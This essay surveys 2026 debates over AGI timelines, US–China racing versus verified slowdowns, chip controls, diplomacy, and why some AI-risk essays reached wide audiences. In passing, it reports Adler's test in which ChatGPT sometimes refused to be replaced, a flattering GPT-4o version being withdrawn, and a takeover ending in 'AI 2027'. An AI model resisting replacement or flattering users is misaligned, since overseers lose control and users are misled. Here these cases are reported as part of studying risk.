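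ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is the test that comes closest to Sutton's concern. It puts players into unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. At launch, people could solve every game and frontier models scored below 1%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi's newsletter, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, Astra scored 100%.

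It is now hard to argue that language models can't learn from the results of their own actions. But the scores don't show lasting learning, because a model can pass by keeping notes on a game in its context window and may start the next game with the same weights. Sutskever's suspicion about tests also applies here. Companies had eight months to practise on similar games, and a rise from under 1% to 79% doesn't by itself show how much of the improvement carries over to anything else.

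The claim that AI needs to learn on the job has held up best. When agents suddenly became useful in late 2025, 80,000 Hours could find no progress on continual learning or world models to explain it. Anyone who thought agents would be useless without these advances was wrong, but it is still an open question whether an AI could do a whole job without them.

The evidence on whole jobs was still poor in the summer of 2026:

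- In a simulated vending-machine business, models turned $500 into about $10,000. The designers thought a good human player could make more than $60,000.
- Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a real café in Stockholm. It hired two baristas and dealt with Swedish officials, but it ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. The café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.
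- On AA-Briefcase, which imitates a month of office work, the leading model met every requirement in only about 3% of tasks.

Models have improved since then, and most new cafés run by people also fail. Still, Karpathy's intern and Sutskever's 15-year-old would be suited to these jobs, because much of the work is learning how the particular business runs.

Two predictions about methods remain unresolved. In January 2025 LeCun said at Davos that within three to five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central part of an AI system. His deadline is January 2030 at the latest, and at the end of 2026 language models are still central to the leading systems. Sutskever predicted that present methods would peter out, but gave no date. Models have kept improving in the year since then. Anthropic's sales had reached a rate of $47 billion a year by May, but this does not contradict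 him, because he expected companies to make a great deal of money whether or not progress stalled.

### Who now expects AGI sooner

Karpathy has changed his views the most of the five, though mainly about agents. Other forecasters have changed their dates more explicitly. Rob Wiblin, who presented the 80,000 Hours review, brought his forecast forward by about a year and thought this was typical of people who follow the subject closely. The review quotes Christiano, who wrote in March 2026 that AI was at around the 90th percentile of his 2021 forecast, meaning it had advanced faster than he had thought likely. He saw signs that a relatively fast takeoff could begin very soon, and considered timelines of one to four years consistent with existing trends.

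The disagreement has narrowed. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, asked Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil how likely an intelligence explosion was to produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo said more than 50% and Erdil about 20%, but both thought even the lower figure called for serious preparation. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is well inside Sutskever's range and is also the year by which Sutton once gave human-level AI a 50% chance.

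In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues for longer timelines. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project puts the chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027 at 35 to 65%, partly because AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli answers that this speedup is evidence only about AI research, since an AI could become a superhuman AI researcher and still lack the data it would need to master other fields. Sutskever made much the same distinction between excelling at what one has practised and learning something new. The mathematical proofs of 2026 don't settle the question, because mathematics is among the easiest subjects to practise.

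### Companies built on the doubts

Sutskever, LeCun and Silver each run a company that will be worth far more if the leading labs have missed something. Sutton works with Keen Technologies, a small company founded by the programmer John Carmack to pursue AGI by other routes. These interests are a reason for caution about their claims, though heads of companies that sell language models have just as strong an interest in the opposite view. The three founders have also taken a risk on their opinions, since each could have had a comfortable career without starting a company. Karpathy's move to Anthropic is harder to explain by a stake in his old forecast, because the company's success would help show that AGI was closer than he predicted.

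Sutskever's interest is clearest in what he says about computing power. He told Patel that SSI had enough for its research even though it had raised only $3 billion, because its rivals spend much of their money on serving customers. He pointed out that researchers developed the Transformer on no more than 64 graphics processors from 2017. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments alone, and that the Transformer became important only after people tested it at increasingly large scales. SSI has since acted as though more computing power would help. It had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), and SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that it would use Nvidia's new chips.

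SSI may also provide the first direct test of what Sutskever thinks is missing. גלעד (2026), in *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*, reported in August that SSI's first product was close to launch and was meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. If the product learns from its users and keeps what it learns, it will support Sutskever's diagnosis and make even the earliest date in his forecast look too late. It may not support LeCun or Sutton, because Globes described the product as a language model in its headline.

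## Former lab staff against a US–China race to AGI

Much of American policy treats AGI as a contest with China. Several former lab staff think an all-out race would be a mistake. They object to different parts of it, and some still want to limit China's access to chips.

### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing China in "Situational Awareness". He expected superintelligence to give a decisive military and economic advantage to whichever country built it first, even if it was only months ahead, and he thought a dictatorship with that advantage might never lose power. He also thought a lead would make AI safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two weeks ahead, could spend months on alignment without being overtaken. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he argued, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for giving up the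 race.

Defence contractors had given Washington a blunter version of the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, as saying "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI." Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Both companies won large defence contracts in those years, so they had a commercial interest in the argument. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and expertise, and the Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

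People who want the US and China to cooperate can also argue for an American lead. According to the economics blog Noahpinion, China is much more likely to agree to safeguards if American AI is comfortably ahead.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for another reason in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments can only guess how far their rivals have got, and that a quick, open race would shorten it. Her argument depends on openness, but countries that think they are in a race have good reason to hide their progress.

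### Adler on what happens after a win

In his January 2025 departure posts, Adler called the race to AGI a very risky gamble with a huge downside. Of his plans for a family and retirement, he asked, "will humanity even make it to that point?", according to the news site Mugglehead. He argued that even a lab that wanted to develop AGI responsibly would face rivals willing to cut corners to catch up, which would push everyone to speed up.

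Later that year, Adler turned to the United States and China. While working on Brundage's AGI Readiness team at OpenAI, he had often wondered what would happen if the United States safely built powerful AI before China did. He concluded that this would settle much less than people assume, because China could still build its own.

Adler gives the example of an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command and control. If China had one that worked even a small percentage of the time, the United States would be in danger, and having a more reliable system of its own would not help. The United States and China therefore each need what Adler calls containment, meaning that the other never builds certain kinds of AI.

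Adler also thinks the United States would need proof that China had stopped trying. Otherwise China might overtake it later, or lose control of an AI while rushing to catch up. Persuading China to stop might take a dominant lead, which the United States may not get even if it stays in front. Researchers have done little work on how to confirm that a country is not building AGI, and he wants much more of it. He also wants both countries to make the world less vulnerable to powerful AI, so that each has less to lose by coming second.

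One reader doubted that China would ever agree to yield. Adler agreed that there was an alternative, in which countries build powerful AI only through international collaboration. His argument does not prove that a race is unwinnable. Aschenbrenner's plan also ends with a deal, so he and Adler disagree mainly about whether to seek it before or after one side has a large lead.

### Brundage on unbridled competition

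In his farewell post in October 2024, Brundage disagreed with people who wanted democracies to race against autocracies. He thought that treating AI as zero-sum increased the risk of corner-cutting on safety and of an attack on Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. He expected Western countries to stay well ahead, but thought cooperation would be necessary anyway because autocracies would still be able to build very sophisticated systems.

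Brundage's chapter in the RAND collection, "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", gives evidence that companies already cut corners. By 2025 their own reports described outside testing that lasted days or weeks, whereas two years earlier some had held a new model back for many months before release. He accepts that better safety processes explain part of the change, but argues that if they explained all of it, companies would catch more faults before launch. OpenAI, for example, had just had to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. Security also lagged behind the companies' own forecasts. They expected extremely capable AI within months or years, but experts at RAND thought they were years away from being able to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their work.

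Most of this evidence comes from competition between American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would still be rivals if China stopped developing AI, so the evidence shows how competition affects safety but not how much of the competitive pressure comes from China.

The security problem bears more directly on the race, because if China can steal what American labs build, the United States funds a lead that it then shares with China. Brundage thought the main limit on other states would then be their computing power for adapting and running the stolen systems.

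Two of the crises he describes are specific to countries. In a "flash war", automated weapons on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market flash crash. In a preemptive war, one country attacks because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that another is about to build AI that could neutralise its nuclear weapons. During the Cold War the two sides had years to develop hotlines and doctrines, whereas the balance in AI can shift within weeks.

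Brundage calls his goal "competitive coexistence", in which companies and countries would keep competing, but under shared standards that outsiders check. He thinks the United States and China could agree on human oversight of AI, on protecting the most capable systems from theft, and on keeping AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Rivals can benefit from each other's security, and each country would generally prefer the other's nuclear weapons, for example, to be well guarded.

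He supports export controls. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, he complained to ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, about an op-ed claiming that R1 showed the controls didn't matter. A clever algorithm gets more out of each chip, but a company with more chips can still do more with the same algorithm. In the RAND chapter he also treats chips as a bargaining tool. A country could buy them if it met the safety standards and let inspectors confirm it. If it cheated, exporters could cut off supplies or even disable chips remotely.

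### Ngo, Kokotajlo's group and Amodei

Ngo has criticised the motives behind the case for racing. He knew Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, where Aschenbrenner advocated for safety. In a 2026 comment connected with his history of the field, Ngo suggested that Aschenbrenner had told himself a race would happen anyway, and that calling for one would at least bring safety ideas to more important people. Others had argued at the time that AGI built in the United States was more likely to be aligned, because people who worried about alignment had more influence there. Insofar as this was the thinking, Ngo called it "bad and self-deceptive reasoning".

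Ngo relied on the text and on his acquaintance with Aschenbrenner, and he admitted he could not remember well what Aschenbrenner said when they discussed it. Even if Ngo is right about the motives, superintelligence could still give the first country to develop it a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project sets out the most detailed sequence of steps. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. Lifland would have it resume development only if talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing.

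Lifland was responding to Amodei, a former OpenAI researcher. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower capability gains so that work on the risks could keep up. In his second essay, at the end of November, he still thought a pause was infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland replied that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China.

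| Writer | On the race | On limiting China's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Adler | Coming first does not end it | Wants containment, which would be hard without such limits |
| Brundage | Dangerous without shared, verified standards | In favour, with access as a reward for compliance |
| Ngo | Safety-minded people who urged it deceived themselves | Takes no position in his comment |
| Lifland, for Kokotajlo's group | Pause and negotiate first | Would try to slow China if talks fail |
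| Amodei | Slow down but stay ahead | In favour |

### Whether there is a race at all

Some outside analysts make a more basic objection. According to Brookings, an American think tank, Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and government rather than to build AGI, and China's best models are several months or more behind America's. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that the lead on benchmarks changes hands monthly and gives no lasting advantage, so what matters is how widely a country uses AI. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, compare the alarm over DeepSeek with the American reaction to Sputnik in 1957.

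This would weaken the case for haste, since the United States would be racing mostly against itself. But government plans can change, and a country that builds ever better general models for its factories may get close to AGI without making it a national goal. Adler and Brundage both treat the competition as real, though Adler denies that it has a finish line.

### A game with two countries

A simple game shows what the disagreement depends on. All the numbers are invented. Two countries each choose to race or to go slowly. If there is no disaster, each gets 6 when both go slowly and 4 when both race. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. An AI disaster gives both countries −20, whoever caused it, and each country that races adds r to the probability of one. The expected payoffs are:

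- both go slowly: 6
- racing alone: 10(1 − r) − 20r = 10 − 30r
- going slowly while the other races: 2(1 − r) − 20r = 2 − 22r
- both race: 4(1 − 2r) − 20 × 2r = 4 − 48r

| Risk added by each racer (r) | Other goes slowly: race or slow | Other races: race or slow | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.4 or 6.0 | 3.0 or 1.6 | Race in both cases |
| 5% | 8.5 or 6.0 | 1.6 or 0.9 | Race in both cases |
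| 10% | 7.0 or 6.0 | −0.8 or −0.2 | Race only if the other goes slowly |
| 15% | 5.5 or 6.0 | −3.2 or −1.3 | Go slowly in both cases |

When r is 2%, both countries race and get about 3 each, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the same term for the labs' own position. Once r passes about 7.7%, a country does better to slow down if the other is racing, and once r passes about 13.3%, it does better to slow down even if the other is slowing down too. Between those figures, each country wants the other to give way, and may try to look too committed to stop.

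Verification helps even when r is low. Suppose both countries promise to go slowly, and each will start racing if it catches the other cheating. Inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, early enough to prevent a lead. At r = 2%, a country that cheats can expect 9.4(1 − q) + 3.0q. Once q is above about 53%, that is less than the 6 it would get by keeping its promise. As the shared danger grows, inspectors can miss more cheating and still deter it. At r = 5%, they need to catch only about 36% of cheats.

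The result also depends on how much the lead is worth. If coming first is worth 20 and coming second −10, racing is the best choice whether or not the rival races, until each racer adds about 35 percentage points of risk. These payoffs roughly match Aschenbrenner's view. James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the RAND collection, doubts that the stakes are this high. If he is right, coming second would be unpleasant but survivable, because a country with nuclear weapons can still destroy an invader's cities, however good the invader's AI is, and has many ways to hide or deliver a bomb.

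An essay in TIME points out that rushing can be the losing move because the winner may be the AI itself. It adds that much depends on how much the danger rises when another country speeds up. If one racer creates the full 15% risk and a second adds nothing, racing against a racer is worth 0.4, compared with −1.3 for going slowly. Against a slow country, racing is worth 5.5, compared with 6 for going slowly. Each country therefore does best by copying the other. If both go slowly, neither gains by cheating, and inspectors are needed only to reassure each country that the other is going slowly too.

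No government knows how large the risk r is. Even Christiano's one-year estimate seemed to shift within two months, and two governments could easily differ by more than that. A country that believes r is 2% will race against one that believes it is 15%. Sharing evidence about the danger may therefore be as useful as inspections.

### Whether anyone could check a deal

The main objection to all this is that AI agreements cannot be verified. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. A uranium enrichment plant is large and distinctive, but the same chips can be used to run a chatbot or plan an attack. To find out how the chips are being used, inspectors would have to look so closely that they would learn military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies instead form a cartel and agree to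 make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by using separate hardware.

Brundage concedes that probably nobody can tell permitted from forbidden uses of a data centre by looking at it from outside. But he argues that inspectors could add up a country's total computing capacity, because a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, large data centres use conspicuous amounts of power, and a chip can do only so many calculations a second. Inspectors could then ask what each part of that capacity was used for and try to shrink the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute". Hardware checks like those in his audit plan might confirm how a chip was used without revealing the data.

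Suppose a country has a million advanced chips and can account for 95% of their work over a year. The other 5% is 50,000 chip-years. If training a forbidden model takes 100,000 chips for three months, or 25,000 chip-years, the country could have trained two in secret. To rule out even one, it would have to account for more than 97.5%. These figures are invented too, but they show why a rough count is not enough. Better algorithms would also shrink the training run that inspectors have to find.

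Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If that is right and each cost $40,000, about 250,000 chips got past the existing controls. China also makes more of its own chips than it used to, and American officials cannot count those at the point of sale.

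A different reply in Adler's argument is that a country that wins the race and wants its rival to stop also has to check that the rival has stopped. If verification is impossible, winning doesn't bring safety either, unless the winner is willing to use force or its superintelligence finds a way to check. Racing postpones the verification problem until the systems are more dangerous. One of his readers added that spying might make agreement easier, since countries that have already lost many of their secrets give up less by letting inspectors in.

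### The chip and distillation measures of 2026

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quoted an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI had narrowed. Two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

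If copying is that easy, racing gains a country less than its supporters think. If the game is changed so that the leader gets 7 and the follower 5, a country does better by letting its rival race and copying the results, whatever r is, and racing alone is no longer worthwhile once r is above about 3.7%. The advisory fits Adler's claim that coming first settles little. A supporter of the race can conclude instead that the United States should stop the copying and keep its lead.

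The next measure addressed a gap that Brundage had noted in 2025, when he wrote that one country might operate a data centre in another. Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips that go to data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to such chips abroad. This expectation supports Brundage's view that computing power still matters after DeepSeek.

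Chip limits may even make a slowdown easier. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and argues that this matters more than its lead of a few months in research. If American labs used half of their computing power for research, they could cut that half by more than three quarters and still have as much for research as China has for everything. Parrack would let companies keep selling AI during the slowdown. His argument suggests that the United States could slow down for a year or two and keep its lead. It is less convincing for the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary, because China would have time to build more chips.

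Analysts told CNA, in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), that the new limits would also test the thaw between the US and China. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group says the US could trade the controls away in deals with China or enforce them strictly, and expects it to do something in between. Brundage proposes a trade in which China would get chips for accepting inspections rather than for buying American goods.

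### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The lab employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which now has 1,386 signatures, described companies and countries as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Schulman and Sutskever were among the signatories who added comments. One signatory warned that pacing would work only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse. In September OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). China called the American appeals for a slowdown a Cold War tactic, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

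Even so, when Xi visited Washington that month, he and Trump agreed to set up an AI safety channel between their governments, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the channel was called the Super Intelligence Dialogue and had a November deadline for its first meeting.

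The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open. Noahpinion had expected China to cooperate if the United States was well ahead. In Shenzhen the United States was ahead but was the more reluctant of the two, at least in public, though Xi risks little by asking for rules that Trump is going to refuse.

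Their one agreement was about military uses of AI. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both presidents wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In 2024 Biden and Xi had agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brundage had expected the two countries to find common ground on human oversight first. The new promise could make a flash war less likely if both armed forces keep it, but Bessent announced no way for either side to check that the other does, and the promise does not slow AI development at the labs.

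## Why some of these essays reached wide audiences

Brundage, Adler and Kokotajlo's group all want the United States and China to accept limits on AI that each country can check, but they have had very different audiences. Kokotajlo's is the best documented. A few weeks after "AI 2027" came out in April 2025, his group, the AI Futures Project, reported in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people had visited the scenario's website and another 166,000 had watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it on Patel's podcast. Team members also appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and on Glenn Beck's show, and spoke at Harvard and OpenAI. Vice President Vance read the scenario, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

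Brundage's resignation also drew coverage from Fortune (2024), Futurism and Business Insider, which published Rafieyan's *Another safety researcher is leaving OpenAI*.

| Work | Published | Evidence of reach | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | June 2024 | Launch interview on Patel's podcast | June 2024 |
| "AI 2027" | April 2025 | Almost 1 million visitors to the website; 166,000 views of the Patel interview | A few weeks after launch |
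| "AI 2027" | April 2025 | Read by Vance | Reported July 2026 |
| Brundage's farewell post | October 2024 | Stories in Fortune, Futurism and Business Insider | October 2024 |
| "Time's Up for AI Policy" | December 2024 | Repost on a personal blog | December 2024 |
| Christiano's "doom" post | April 2023 | Fortune quoted two of his estimates, but from a podcast | 2023 |
| Ngo's "Third-wave" talk | March 2025 | 99 points and 23 comments on LessWrong | October 2025 |
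| Adler's essay on ChatGPT | October 2025 | Publication in the New York Times | October 2025 |

Only the first row for "AI 2027" counts an audience directly, and its numbers are self-reported. The forum score is hard to interpret because LessWrong gives more weight to votes from established members. Eleven people wrote the 23 comments under *Third wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, and seven of those comments were Ngo's replies.

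Most visits to the *AI 2027* website were probably too short for a full reading. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the scenario as "read by millions", but Similarweb (2025) estimated that the average visit in October 2025 lasted 2 minutes 45 seconds, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario runs to about 50 pages. If reading it takes 100 minutes, at most 2.75% of those visits could have been full readings in one sitting, because those readings alone would account for the entire average. At that rate, a million visitors would produce at most 27,500 full readings. Early visitors may well have stayed longer than those in October, and others used the PDF or the audio version. Still, most people who know "AI 2027" probably know it from an interview or a summary.

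### Resignations as news

Brundage published two essays on much the same subject two months apart. Reporters could cover the farewell post as news, because it announced a departure from a famous company and fitted a pattern of safety researchers leaving OpenAI. Fortune's story began with OpenAI losing "another" safety researcher and also covered a former colleague's copyright allegations. Business Insider used the same word in its headline. When Ngo resigned three weeks later, Transformer's headline began "Yet another".

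Futurism built its story around Brundage's sentence that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready, "and the world is also not ready." The story mentioned his doubts about the term AGI. But it also suggested that he might not think OpenAI was being careful enough, although Brundage had written that he expected the company's leaders to agree with him about readiness.

"Time's Up for AI Policy" had a more alarming forecast and a list of demands with a deadline, but it gave reporters less to report. OpenAI's announcement of o3 prompted the essay, and reporters could cover that without mentioning Brundage. The essay received much less coverage than three news stories. A personal blog reposted it two days later, with a link to Brundage's farewell post and a note from the blogger, who was worried about the future of their children and grandchildren.

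The two essays differ in timing as well as subject, so the comparison can't show that the resignation alone explains the difference in their reach. "Time's Up" appeared five days before Christmas, between an election and a new administration. Earlier that month, Leicht (2024) had written in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that the opening ChatGPT created for AI safety policy was starting to look too small for people's ambitions for it.

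Likes on Brundage's later posts give a rough idea of his usual following. As of 26 June 2025, the 11 posts from that year with a visible count had between 6 and 47 likes each, with a median of 26. His prompt reactions to Vance's Paris speech and DeepSeek's R1 had 46 each, while his detailed comments on the draft European code had 10. These counts suggest that writing about the news helped, though not always. A post on the crisis in Iran and its implications for AI inspections had only 11 likes, but it was eight days old at the time, so some readers may not have reached it yet. The most popular post, a list of topics he was leaving to other people, was not about the news.

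The wording of a resignation announcement probably affects how much coverage it gets. Ngo and Adler both left OpenAI in November 2024. Ngo's message to colleagues gave no single reason for leaving, which is hard to turn into a headline. Adler announced his departure late the following January, when DeepSeek had put AI on front pages, and said he was "pretty terrified", which BGR quoted in its headline.

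A more extreme case came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Bryant (2026) reports in *A.I. policy paralysis at a time of A.I. panic* that the warning instantly made global headlines. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was above 10%. Readers could then get the same message from someone staying at the company, but Coxon's resignation had started the exchange.

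### A person or a number

Two of Adler's pieces allow a comparison between the appeal of a named victim and that of test results. In June 2025, TechCrunch covered his experiment in which ChatGPT played diving software and sometimes refused to be replaced. That October, TechCrunch, Fortune and Futurism covered his analysis of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. This suggests that Brooks's story had somewhat wider appeal, but the comparison is imperfect because The New York Times had already reported on Brooks, and the diving experiment also involved a person in danger, though an imaginary one.

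Adler's essay in the Times appeared about two weeks after Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica. It combined a current controversy, Adler's experience of the same problem inside OpenAI, and a two-word demand, "Prove it". Any of these could have persuaded an editor to run it. Publication in the Times gave the essay access to an audience that no forum or personal newsletter in the table could offer.

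Fortune quoted the rough figures Christiano had given on a podcast rather than the careful breakdown in his forum post. A headline likewise turned his looser remark about takeover risk in November 2026 into "about 10%."

Ngo's "Third-wave" talk was probably hard for outsiders to get into, because he gave it to an effective altruism audience and assumed an interest in the movement's history and in how virtue ethics differs from other moral theories. A popular work can still contain some forum jargon. "AI 2027" is full of terms such as "superhuman coder", but Alexander, an experienced popular writer, rewrote the text in a livelier style after the other authors had worked out its content.

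### The same team, two scenarios

The AI Futures Project published a second scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe it as what they think should happen, whereas "AI 2027" was a forecast.

In the story, the United States and China agree to ban rapid, automated AI research. Companies publish everything about their research except the model weights, so outsiders can check their work and dozens of other companies can catch up. New data centres go up where the rival country can destroy them if the deal collapses ("mutually assured compute destruction"). Superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without the deal.

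Even in this slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year at its fastest, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. The authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if that happened, he would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

| | "AI 2027" | "AI 2040: Plan A" |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A forecast | A recommendation |
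| Length | About 50 pages | About 90 pages |
| Ending | One takeover, one narrow escape | A cautious handover to AI in 2040 |
| Alexander's part | Named author | Worked on it, but not a named author |
| Launch | Interview on Patel's podcast | Shared first with Axios |
| Response | Almost 1 million visitors within weeks | 200 likes on the announcement by November 2026 |

The figure for Plan A's length comes from SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*. Likes on a newsletter post and visits to a website measure different things, so the last row does not show that fewer people saw Plan A. It had serious coverage, including long interviews with 80,000 Hours and Lawfare, but both outlets, like Axios and Semafor, introduced it by referring to "AI 2027". Part of its audience came from the success of that first scenario, which is a reason to doubt that an unknown writer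 could have got the same attention with the same text.

Both scenarios have a dedicated website, a year in the title and a step-by-step story. Oliver Habryka and two colleagues at Lightcone designed the first site, and the AI Futures Project had someone working on communications. Brundage had a newsletter but no such team. "Situational Awareness" also launched with its own website and an interview with Patel, though it is a long argument rather than a story. A good launch may therefore explain the wide reach of the two famous works better than the story form does.

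Kokotajlo's first scenario supports the idea that the launch of "AI 2027", which he also led, helped it reach a wide audience. His 2021 forum post "What 2026 Looks Like" also made dated, year-by-year predictions about AI, but it had no special website or podcast tour, and it did not make him famous at the time. Timing could explain the difference as easily as the launch does, because ChatGPT didn't exist yet and few people outside the field were interested in such forecasts.

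### Forecasts, dates and requests

Critics objected to the two scenarios on partly different grounds. Many critics of "AI 2027" disputed its predictions, arguing that one slow step in AI research could hold up all the rest, or that the timelines model would forecast AGI soon from almost any starting point, even "a sloth with an abacus". Plan A met a similar objection, that superintelligence is not coming any time soon, which Zvi called the strongest and loudest in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But critics also questioned whether anyone would carry the plan out. Zvi's list of ten other criticisms begins with the claims that America would never do it and that China would never do it, and Semafor wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale". A forecast is easier to keep arguing about because events keep supplying new evidence, while a reader who thinks a plan is politically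 impossible can dismiss it without further argument.

Ngo, who helped critique drafts of Plan A, advised removing the dates so that readers would not fix on 2040. Zvi replied that a story like this needs dates, and that critics would have mocked it for leaving them out. The experience with *AI 2027* supports both views. The date made the scenario memorable and let admirers point in 2026 to what had come true, such as the rise of coding agents, which *Introducing Plan A* (2026) counts in the scenario's favour. But the date also misled people, and in November 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their median forecasts were somewhat later.

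The gap between the two arises because a story that always follows the likeliest next step leaves out delays that are each unlikely, so it will probably turn out too fast. In its reply to a reader who had written a slower scenario, the AI Futures Project imagined three events that might each delay AI: a market crash, a war over Taiwan and widespread public unrest. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

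The widely covered pieces can each be summed up in one alarming sentence, which would be hard to do with Brundage's four areas of regulation or Ngo's three waves. Aschenbrenner also made a simple demand, that the United States treat AGI as a national project and beat China. "AI 2027" instead called itself "not a recommendation or exhortation" and asked only for argument. It offered bets to sceptics and prizes for rival scenarios, which gave readers a reason to respond.

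Complicated proposals get reduced to one-sentence summaries. Zvi expected most people who discussed Plan A never to read it, and thought the points most likely to reach them were slowing down, making a deal with China and monitoring computing power. Axios shortened the message further, to "slow everything down", although the plan includes an economy that doubles every year.

The effect of endorsements is harder to assess. Alexander had a large readership, and in *Introducing AI 2027* he recommended Kokotajlo on the strength of the 2021 post and mentioned his dramatic break with OpenAI, which the New York Times had covered. Kokotajlo's resignation therefore helped promote the scenario. Plan A had praise from Adler, Nate Soares of MIRI and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, but readers outside AI are unlikely to know them. Their support also did little to persuade readers who rejected the premise. The journalist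 Timothy B. Lee wrote that an "epistemic chasm" separated him from people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful.

### What research suggests

In *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman examined almost 7,000 New York Times articles to see which ones reached the newspaper's most-emailed list. An article one standard deviation above average for anger was about a third more likely to make the list, and one equally high in anxiety was about a fifth more likely. Sadder articles were less likely to make it. These effects remained after they controlled for how prominently the newspaper had displayed each article.

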